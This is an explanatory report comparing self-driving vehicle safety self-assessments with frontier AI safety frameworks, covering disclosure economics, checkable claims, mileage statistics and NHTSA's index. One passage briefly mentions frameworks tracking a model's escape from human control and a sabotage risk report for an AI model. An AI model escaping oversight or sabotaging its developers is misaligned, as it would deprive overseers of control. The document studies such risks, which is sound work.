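# What Developers' Own Safety Documents Reveal to Regulators and the Public: Self-Driving Vehicle Self-Assessments and Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

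## The two kinds of safety document and how they came about

Companies that build self-driving vehicles and companies that build the most capable AI models both publish accounts of how they manage safety. In the United States, the vehicle developer's account is the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), which describes how the company addresses twelve aspects of safety listed in 2017 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The AI developer's account is the frontier AI safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable, or "frontier", models. Both began as voluntary documents. In both, the company that hopes to deploy the technology chooses what to disclose about it. The readers are regulators, state officials, customers and members of the public, who mostly cannot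 see the underlying tests.

### Vehicle self-assessments

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5, and the term ADS covers the top three levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 vehicle drives itself within certain limits, and a level 5 vehicle would do so anywhere. Driver-assistance features that need a person's constant attention are below level 3, so they don't count as ADS.

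NHTSA first set out what it hoped to hear from developers of such systems in September 2016, in a policy with a 15-point "Safety Assessment". A year later it replaced that policy with a shorter one. The agency's web page *Automated Driving Systems* explains the cuts: NHTSA dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification, on the ground that these were speculative or outside its authority, and it narrowed data sharing to what investigators need to reconstruct a crash. Twelve elements remained, and NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, published in September 2017, describes them as follows:

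1. *System safety*: an engineering process that includes hazard analysis, backup arrangements for malfunctions and careful control of software changes.
2. *Operational design domain*: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer designed the system.
3. *Object and event detection and response*: how the system perceives and reacts to other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, emergency vehicles and road works.
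4. *Fallback*: how the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop out of traffic, when something fails.
5. *Validation methods*: the mix of simulation, test-track and on-road testing.
6. *Human–machine interface*: the signals that inform occupants, remote staff and other road users of what the system is doing.
7. *Vehicle cybersecurity*: protection against attack, and the reporting of weaknesses to the rest of the industry.
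8. *Crashworthiness*: protection of occupants, including those in unusual seating layouts, and compatibility with other vehicles in a collision.
9. *Post-crash behaviour*: a return to a safe state after a crash, for instance by cutting power or fuel.
10. *Data recording*: enough information to reconstruct a crash, including whether the system or a person was in control.
11. *Consumer education and training*: what staff, dealers and buyers need to know about the system's limits.
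12. *Federal, state and local laws*: how the vehicle obeys traffic law, and what it does when safety calls for a breach, such as crossing a double line to pass a broken-down car.

For most of the twelve elements, NHTSA encouraged developers to have a documented process for assessment, testing and validation. It set no pass mark for any of them, noting that there was not yet a single standard for measuring a company's methods. It also suggested that companies state, for each element, either that they considered it during development or that it does not apply. A developer can follow that advice for all twelve elements without giving any test results.

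NHTSA's model answer, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, is one page long and covers only crashworthiness, for an imaginary level 4 vehicle with four seats and two large doors. It suggests summarizing crash simulations and physical tests, the benchmarks, and information on children, unusual seating positions and pedestrians. NHTSA supplied no worked example for the other eleven elements. Crashworthiness is arguably the element closest to ordinary car engineering, so developers had the least guidance on the parts that are new, such as how to show that the software drives well enough.

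According to NHTSA, the VSSA should show the public, particularly states and consumers, that developers are considering safety, communicating and collaborating with the Department of Transportation, encouraging the industry to establish its own safety norms, and building "public trust, acceptance, and confidence through transparent testing and deployment". None of these four purposes is to help a reader decide whether a particular vehicle is safe enough, and the guidance provides no way to tell whether the public's trust is deserved. NHTSA adds that companies can showcase their approach without revealing intellectual property, and it advises them to leave out confidential business information.

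A company writes its self-assessment in whatever format it likes, publishes it, and may notify NHTSA. NHTSA's *Paperwork Reduction Act Statement for the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* leaves notification to the company's discretion and estimates the whole effort at about 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks for one person. The agency then adds a link to an online index, its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, under a notice that inclusion is neither endorsement nor approval. No company has to publish an assessment before it starts testing on public roads, or wait for a reply if it does publish one. People often describe these documents as "filed" with the government, and NHTSA has encouraged this because its own web page at one point describes companies as electing to "submit" an assessment, although it clarifies further down that submission is not required.

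In a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), NHTSA calls the index a "pointer system". It links to documents on companies' own websites, so a link stops working when the company's page goes offline. The agency has removed dead links for companies including Uber, Argo AI and Starsky Robotics. Fewer than half of the developers that NHTSA counted in late 2024 had ever published a VSSA, and the agency knew of none that had updated its full document.

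Two organisations used the same renewal process to ask for stricter requirements. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but makes no rules, recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and set up a process to evaluate them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, objected that companies did not have to describe any plan for sharing data that "could validate or contradict safety claims". It proposed that they explain where they would publish crash figures and the amount of driving over which the crashes occurred. NHTSA answered that the renewal concerned only the existing collection of information and could not change the 2017 guidance, so the guidance on what the assessments should contain stayed the same.

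According to NHTSA, some states with a permit process for testing or deployment may consider a VSSA, and states also use VSSAs to brief police and first responders. In 2017, however, the agency had strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into law. NHTSA kept its older powers under the voluntary approach, so it can still investigate a defect in an automated vehicle and manage a recall, whatever the company has published.

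### Frontier AI safety frameworks

The AI documents have a shorter and less tidy history. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023 and to METR itself, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of model capability and the precautions each level would require.

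Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives three reasons: to show how companies were putting voluntary commitments into practice, to spread good practice, and to increase public trust. Public trust had also been among NHTSA's reasons. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

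Developers made a firmer promise at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included the large American developers, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, in France.

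The commitments cover more than publication. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to give examples of situations that would cross them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The companies make this assessment themselves, and they promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit of disclosure, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

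Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, about ten months after the French summit, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework. Its list includes ten of the original sixteen companies, along with NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. The other six original companies, which are not on the list, are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

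METR also identified nine recurring components in the twelve frameworks, which together form a chain of reasoning. The company first names the risks it will track. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and a few companies add manipulation or a model's escape from human control. For each risk, the company then describes a threshold, usually a capability that would make severe harm markedly easier. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds.

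Nine frameworks cover when or how often to test how close a model is to the danger threshold. Seven state an intention to draw out the model's full ability in these tests, because a weak test can place a dangerous model below the threshold. The frameworks describe two main kinds of safeguard. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that would let a thief run it. All twelve cover measures against misuse once the model is in use, such as restrictions on access. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

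The last components concern governance, meaning who inside the company makes decisions and who oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a named officer carries out the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, the board approves changes, and a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own main procedures. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. METR's tallies record only whether a component is present, not how strict it is. It is still telling that all twelve companies kept a way to revise their frameworks, while four gave no condition for halting development.

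### Framework, system card and risk report

A framework is a policy. Information about a particular model is usually in its system card (some companies call it a model card), a report on test results and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. A risk report periodically assesses the severe risks from a company's AI systems taken together, including systems that only its own staff use. Anthropic's current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover every model the company has released, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The company may redact the public version.

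Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how the documents work together. The company's framework at the time set a threshold for models able to automate AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case about the dangers of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged in the system card that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. So it also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Readers had to look beyond the framework to learn how close the company thought Opus 4.6 was to the threshold.

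### What each document is about

A VSSA concerns a product that exists, at least as a prototype, in a setting that its operational design domain describes. NHTSA's suggested acknowledgment says, in the past tense, that the company considered a given element while developing "the subject feature". Such a statement is already true or false when it is published, and an outsider with the right records could in principle show that a false one is false.

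Most of what matters in a framework is conditional: if a model reaches a given capability, the company will take a given precaution. No such model may exist on the day of publication, so the promise cannot yet be kept or broken. It takes effect when a model approaches the threshold, and the company itself normally decides whether one has. Frameworks also describe safeguards already in place, and a VSSA can include plans, but the two documents still go out of date differently. A vehicle self-assessment becomes outdated when the software changes and the text does not, whereas a framework's text can change before the promise takes effect. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's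 own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. California now requires large developers by law to publish a framework and comply with it, but companies can still choose how much to promise in it.

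## When a company's safety statement can inform and be checked

A company that can choose what to disclose will usually prefer to leave out whatever makes it look bad. In 1981 two economists showed, in separate papers, that under certain conditions this does not help the company, because readers treat the omission as bad news. If those conditions held for safety documents, it would hardly matter that vehicle self-assessments and AI frameworks began as voluntary. They mostly do not hold, and the reasons suggest what a document needs before an outsider can rely on it.

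### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose three firms have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Readers know the three scores but not which firm has which, and they value each firm at the score they expect it to have. A firm can publish its own score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all three stay silent, readers expect the average, 60, from each of them, so the best firm gains 30 points by publishing. Readers then know that each silent firm has either 60 or 30, so they expect 45, and the middle firm gains by publishing too. Readers can then work out the worst firm's score whether or not it publishes.

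*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the result does not depend on competition. In its example, a single seller offers boxes of apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. By the same logic, a reader should assume that a company reporting "fewer than ten crashes" had nine.

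Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer does best to assume that any missing data are very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then does best to disclose everything. Milgrom also meant the model to apply to a regulated firm dealing with its regulator.

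In Grossman's model, a compulsory disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers already disclose all they know. But he confined the argument to statements that cost almost nothing to communicate and that anyone can verify after the sale. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say what "best" means. Milgrom's version also requires a buyer who can tell that the salesman has withheld something.

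### Where the argument breaks down

Without verification, all three firms will claim a score of 90, so readers learn nothing and go back to expecting 60. Better wording does not help the best firm, because the other two can copy any phrase that raises readers' expectations. Economists call statements "cheap talk" when firms lose nothing by making them and readers can't verify them.

A statement that nobody checks can still carry some information when the two sides want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. A vehicle developer that would itself suffer from a premature launch might credibly distinguish "ready for city streets" from "still a prototype", but readers would have no reason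 to believe any finer distinction. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes, where identical interests make full honesty possible and directly opposed interests leave statements with no information. Developers and the public both want to avoid disasters, but they may disagree about how much delay to accept to avoid one. An unchecked safety statement is therefore probably informative in broad terms, but not in its details.

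*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as opposite ends of a continuum. Most safety documents fall in between, because readers can check parts of them and a company that lies risks a lawsuit or a scandal.

Another obstacle is that publishing a score takes staff time and gives secrets away to competitors. Suppose a firm's losses are equivalent to 20 points. The best firm still publishes, because 90 minus 20 is 70, which beats the 60 readers would assume if it stayed silent. Readers now expect 45 from a silent firm. The middle firm would be left with 40 after publishing, so it stays silent alongside the worst one, and readers underrate the middle firm and overrate the worst. The result depends on what readers already believe. If they had taken silence to mean 30 from the start, the middle firm would have published.

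NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment takes 600 hours, which suggests that a large company can easily write one. The greater deterrent is probably what competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers could learn from it. AI developers also have a good reason to withhold details of a dangerous capability, because those details could help someone misuse it, and the Seoul commitments allow them to do so. A reader who finds a gap in an AI document therefore cannot easily tell whether the company is protecting the public or hiding a poor result. Extreme skepticism would be unfair to careful companies, although without it careless ones would escape scrutiny.

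The argument also assumes that readers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or send nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. By Milgrom's reasoning, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers who get no report should guess 1.

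The senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and the more leniency they expected, the more they withheld. In the example of the three firms, if readers value a silent firm at 50 instead of 30, the worst firm gains 20 points by staying silent. Readers of safety documents are likely to learn even more slowly than the receivers did, because serious accidents are rare and someone who trusted a document that disclosed little may see no sign for a long time that this was a mistake.

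### Seven features of a checkable document

A statement is informative if it would change a reasonable reader's estimate of how safe the system is. It is checkable if someone outside the company could discover that it is false. Neither property guarantees the other. The number of seats in a robotaxi is easy to check but has little bearing on how safely it drives. A company's report that it found no dangerous behaviour in an internal test would matter a great deal if readers had a reason to believe it. Seven features help make a document checkable.

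1. *A specific claim.* The company writes about a named system in a stated setting, in terms that are either true or false.
2. *A measure with a stated limit.* The company names what it counts and the value at which it would have to admit failure. Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a study that the research organisation RAND undertook after an approach from Uber, add that a measure must be valid, feasible, reliable and impossible to manipulate.
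3. *An exposure figure.* This is the amount of use over which the company counted events, such as miles driven. For an AI model it might be the number of times that testers tried to defeat a safeguard.
4. *A dated version with a record of changes.* Readers need to know which software the claim concerns, and whether the company has since reworded the claim.
5. *Access to the evidence by someone outside the company.* A regulator, auditor or researcher can inspect the logs or repeat the tests.
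6. *Independent data on events.* Police, insurers or hospitals record some of the same events, so an outsider can find incidents that are missing from the company's own records.
7. *A penalty for falsehood.* The company loses something substantial if the claim turns out to be untrue.

A typical safety statement, invented here as an example, might read, "We test our vehicles rigorously and put them on the road only when they are safe." It has none of the seven features. Nobody can show that the testing was not rigorous, because the company has not defined the word. A crash would not refute the statement either, since the company could reply that "safe" never meant free of crashes. A heavy penalty for false statements would do little, because the statement makes no claim definite enough to be proved false.

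A precise statement, also invented, might read: "From January to June 2026, version 8.2 of our system drove 12 million miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel and had six crashes in which police recorded an injury, or 0.5 per million miles, against our limit of 0.8." This claim is specific because it gives a measure, a limit, the number of miles driven and the system version. Readers would still need a separate record of changes to learn, for example, whether the limit was 0.4 until May.

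An outsider could search police records for a crash the company left out. The mileage is harder to check because usually only the company knows it. A dishonest company could halve its reported crash rate by doubling the mileage it reports, and catching that requires access to the vehicle logs. A company can write a precise statement on its own, but outside access, independent records and penalties generally depend on a regulator, a court or a contract. Without them, even a precise statement may give outsiders little reason to believe it.

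Penalties can also take the form of payments under a warranty. Grossman considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify. A buyer cannot easily tell how well a manufacturer has built a car but can see when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of making a claim about construction. A company that agreed to pay for every injury its vehicles caused would give a similar assurance and have less need to persuade anyone about its engineering.

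### How many miles a safety claim needs

Even an honest company with perfect records may have too little experience to support its claim. Another RAND study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how much driving would be enough.

The simplest case is a fleet that has had no failures at all. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)^n. If F is high, a long clean run is unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5% and solve for F:

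(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a very small F the natural logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F, so the equation reduces to n ≈ 3/F. With no failures in n miles, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n miles would be less than 5%.

American drivers in 2013 were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Injuries and crashes are more common, so the same comparison takes much less driving. A fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported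 injury to match the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, or 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to match the human crash rate.

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2025) puts the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the required mileage to about 250 million. The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. With its figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, that correction would raise the required mileage by about 9%. Fleet size has a much bigger effect on how long the driving would take. In 2016 a fleet of 100 was larger than any known to exist, but 2,500 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in six months.

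A record with no deaths is also the most favourable case. After one death, the upper limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs some 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles really are 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the fleet of 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Smaller differences take more driving to detect, so if the vehicles are only 5% safer, the study would need 215 billion miles.

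In the invented sentence about Phoenix, six injury crashes in 12 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million, below the company's limit of 0.8. But with six events, the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate is about 11.8/n, or 0.99 per million miles. The company can truthfully report that its observed rate was below 0.8, but it has not shown that the underlying rate is. The sentence would be more informative if it included the range of uncertainty.

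The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Developers update their software often, and each significant update makes it unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. If the count restarted from zero each time, a developer that updates every few months could not drive enough miles to support a claim about deaths. If all the miles counted, the total would include some driven by software that the company has since replaced. This is a practical reason for a safety statement to name the software version.

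The same formula applies to tests of AI models. If testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and always fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 in 1,000. At that limit, a million similar attempts by users would produce 3,000 successes. The actual number could be higher, because the formula treats attempts as independent, but a user who finds a method that works will repeat it and may share it.

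A self-assessment written before launch therefore cannot rely on test driving to support its claims about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would also need other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recommend "leading" measures, which track events that are more frequent than injuries and correlate with them, such as traffic violations. These measures give usable numbers sooner, provided they really do correlate with harm.

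### When the data do not fit the claim

Even accurate, plentiful data may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, which uses self-driving vehicles as its case, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators collect crash and disengagement reports for monitoring, but people misread the reports as if they were designed to rank companies. They describe four kinds of mismatch between data and claim.

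A construct mismatch occurs when someone measures something other than the quality they want to know about. An example is the number of disengagements, which are occasions when a test driver takes over or the system gives up control. A company that tells its test drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt can record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its software is better. Companies can also manipulate the figure, since changing the drivers' instructions can improve it without improving the vehicle.

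An exposure mismatch arises when someone compares counts of events without accounting for differences in the opportunity for them to happen. A company with twenty crashes in ten million miles has a better record than one with ten crashes in one million miles, but a table of crash counts alone would rank it worse. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the compulsory reports alone.

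A domain mismatch occurs when the data come from one set of conditions and the claim covers another. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that comparisons between automated and ordinary vehicles are likely to be biased unless both sets of data come from the same operational design domain. The bias can be large even within one city. Scanlon and colleagues describe an analysis of an automated fleet in San Francisco that began testing in areas where the crash rate for ordinary vehicles was below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier districts, and the benchmark rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the average. The fleet's own crash rate could therefore have risen even if its driving had improved.

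A capture mismatch comes from differences in how events get into the record. A robotaxi's sensors can register every scrape, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. A company that compared its own complete log with the reported figure would make its vehicles' crash rate look about twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is. The mismatch can also favour the company, for example if it never learns of some crashes because it receives no data from the vehicle afterwards.

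Lin and colleagues connect this last mismatch to a governance problem. The organisation with the best data on a system is usually its operator, which also has the most to gain from a good result. They would keep operators involved, because nobody could do the analysis properly without them, but they ask for openness about definitions and methods, backed by independent replication, outside audits and controlled access to data. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for the robotaxi company Waymo, also call for peer review and for data access for independent researchers. Waymo might well benefit from such scrutiny if its record is as good as it believes, just as Grossman argues that a seller with good apples wants buyers to count them.

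As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written specification (not a legal agreement) that starts from the claim someone wants to make and works back to the evidence it requires. The evaluator defines the capability in question, the measure of exposure, the conditions to which the claim applies, and how events are recorded and classified. The contract also covers who has access to the data, how the evaluator chose the comparison, and how independent the evaluator is. Ideally, the evaluator does all this before deployment, because exposure data that nobody recorded at the time may be impossible to recover.

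The contract and the seven features deal with different failures. A company could publish exact figures, open its logs to auditors and face heavy fines for lying, and still claim, based on driving in sunny Phoenix, that its vehicles are safe in snow. Auditors could confirm every figure without showing that this conclusion is right.

Lin and colleagues' proposal is still conceptual. They estimate no safety rates and acknowledge that its use outside driving needs more study. Exposure looks like the hardest part to transfer to AI models. Miles are a crude measure, but anyone can count them. The developer of a general-purpose model could divide its incidents by users, conversations or completed tasks, and each choice would give a different impression of safety.

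## Who published vehicle self-assessments, and who did not

Readers can treat the lack of a self-assessment as a bad sign only if they know which companies haven't published one. NHTSA lists only the developers that have, so outsiders must identify the others themselves. The agency's best count of companies that might write a self-assessment dates from October 2024, when its approval to collect them was about to expire and it had to estimate how much work its request would cause.

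### NHTSA's count

NHTSA combined three lists: companies on its VSSA index, holders of California permits to test or deploy automated vehicles, and companies that had reported an incident under its Standing General Order, which makes crash reporting compulsory. It then removed companies that no longer operated in the United States. Of the 59 that remained, 27 had published a VSSA or a safety web page since 2017. Two of the 27 had only a web page, and four had links that no longer worked. A reader who followed the links could therefore find a structured document from 21 of the 59 companies, or 36%.

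The method probably overstates the share of companies that published a VSSA. It counts every company on the VSSA index, but counts other companies only if they hold a California permit or have reported an incident. A developer that tested only in Texas, published nothing and had no reportable crash would be missing from the 59. However, some of the 32 companies without a VSSA may have had little to describe yet. NHTSA did not expect all of them to publish, because the companies and their systems differed in maturity.

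NHTSA broke the 27 down as follows:

| Date or status in NHTSA's 2025 notice | Companies |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 4 |
| Web page only | 2 |
| Dead link | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

Some of the years can't be dates of first publication, though they look like it. *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a presentation by a NHTSA official, listed 16 documents that were already public in June 2019. Ten of those were still on the index in 2026, but the table has only two documents from 2018 and 2019 and six undated entries, too few to account for all ten. NHTSA may have recorded the date on whatever file each link opened in 2024. If so, some companies had replaced an old document with a new one, and the agency was wrong to think that nobody had updated a full VSSA. It knew only of appendices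 added by two companies.

The table is therefore a poor guide to whether publication sped up or slowed down. The agency's own forecasts, which it has cut twice, are a better guide. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2021 for the previous renewal, the agency had originally allowed for 60 companies each publishing once a year. In 2021 it expected each to publish once every three years, or 20 documents a year in total. The table shows twelve documents from 2022 through 2024, and in 2025 NHTSA lowered its forecast to four a year.

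The cost of writing a VSSA does not explain much of the shortfall. NHTSA values the 600 hours of staff time at $70,596. It allots 90 hours each to fallback, validation methods and data recording, but only 25 to cybersecurity. Most of this work is turning existing records into something the public can read. In 2021 NHTSA concluded that no company was documenting its safety work solely for a VSSA, and dropped the 835 hours per company it had previously allowed for extra documentation. A company without a VSSA may therefore have the same internal records as one that published. The lack of a VSSA is much weaker evidence of how carefully a company tests than of how much it wants to tell the public.

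### Comparisons with California permits

Before NHTSA combined its lists, people usually compared the number of VSSAs with the number of companies licensed to test in California. In 2020, Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, told a conference that only 23 of the 66 companies with California testing permits had published one, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. That suggests a response rate of 35%.

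Dividing the 23 publishers by the 66 California permit holders does not give a true response rate, because the two groups are different sets of companies. A shuttle company that operates only in Florida, for instance, can publish a VSSA without ever applying for a California permit. If six of the 23 publishers had no California permit, for example, the rate among permit holders would be 17 out of 66, or 26%. The actual overlap cannot be calculated from the two totals alone.

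The number of permit holders is uncertain too. NHTSA reported that California had issued permits to 58 companies in total by the end of December 2020, fewer than the 66 Becic had cited earlier that year. Developers had published 26 VSSAs by then, so the same rough division gives 45%. About half of the apparent improvement from 35% comes from the smaller denominator. Still, every available count suggests that many developers published no VSSA, even though NHTSA was, in Williams's words, "strongly encouraging" them to do so.

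### Who is on the index, and who has left it

In August 2026 NHTSA listed 26 company disclosures and named nine other companies whose links it had removed because they were no longer active: Argo AI, AutoX, Local Motors, Locomation, Lyft, Robomart, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Uber.

A working link does not mean that the company is still developing the vehicle. The list still includes Apple, which abandoned its car project in 2024; Ike, a self-driving truck developer that Nuro, another listed company, bought at the end of 2020; and GM, which stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024. A state official who used the index to find out which companies might soon be testing on local roads would get several wrong answers.

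Tesla, one of the best-known companies in the field, launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 but is in neither list. Its absence does not prove that it never wrote a self-assessment, because companies don't have to notify NHTSA when they publish, but anyone who checks the official source won't find one. BMW is also missing from both lists, although it once published a safety assessment of a level 3 system. NHTSA does not explain the omission.

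At least one document has disappeared from the index without appearing among NHTSA's listed removals. In 2019 Williams listed two entries for Mercedes-Benz, one for a level 3 system and another, with the supplier Bosch, for levels 4 and 5. Only the first is still on the index. The missing Mercedes-Benz document, the 26 current entries and the nine listed removals bring the number of published disclosures to at least 36. NHTSA's 2025 figure of 27 left out some that had already been removed.

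These losses matter because a safety claim is often most useful after something has gone wrong. If a vehicle crashes, an investigator or a journalist may want to know what the company had told the public about its test drivers or its emergency braking. If a company fails, its self-assessment might show whether an outsider could have foreseen the failure. The index is worst at preserving documents from failed companies, because their websites tend to shut down too. A sample of only the surviving VSSAs therefore favours companies that stayed in business, or whose new owners kept the old page running.

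Assessments from active companies can also disappear from the index, as Robomart's did. According to NHTSA's summer 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency is reviewing Robomart's application to run a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board, under an exemption from a federal safety standard. NHTSA plans to invite public comment on the application, but people who want to compare it with Robomart's VSSA, which was on the index in 2019, will no longer find the VSSA there.

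Readers can see that a document is missing when its link is dead, but if a company puts a new file at the same address, the link keeps working and the earlier text is lost unless somebody saved a copy. NHTSA already spends about two minutes posting each document, and with little extra work it could prevent both kinds of loss by storing a dated copy when it adds the link.

### The 2024–25 renewal

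When NHTSA invited comments on renewing the collection in October 2024, it received three, one of them about vehicle lighting. The other two, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the NTSB, supported the renewal but asked for stricter requirements.

IIHS proposed that companies "describe how and where they will make crash and exposure data publicly available". This was a modest request, since a company would not have to put any figures in the VSSA itself, but it would have committed the company to publishing its mileage as well as its crashes. IIHS wanted this data to be independent of California's rules and the Standing General Order. That independence would matter if the government weakened or withdrew the order, which IIHS described in 2026 as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles equipped with driving automation.

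The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". She referred NHTSA to the board's recommendations for compulsory self-assessments that the agency would evaluate. The board made these recommendations in 2019, after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to a letter from NHTSA (2020), any company testing a system under development on public roads, or intending to, would have to submit a self-assessment, and NHTSA would have to determine whether the company's plans included appropriate safeguards. Becic explained in 2020 that states could use this federal judgement, made before testing began, to decide whether to allow it. FreightWaves quotes him calling such approval "a minimal safeguard for testing".

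In April 2020, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA consider school bus operations when examining self-assessments, and NHTSA still lists that recommendation as open. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the board again asked for a requirement that safety-critical information on systems under development be available and evaluated.

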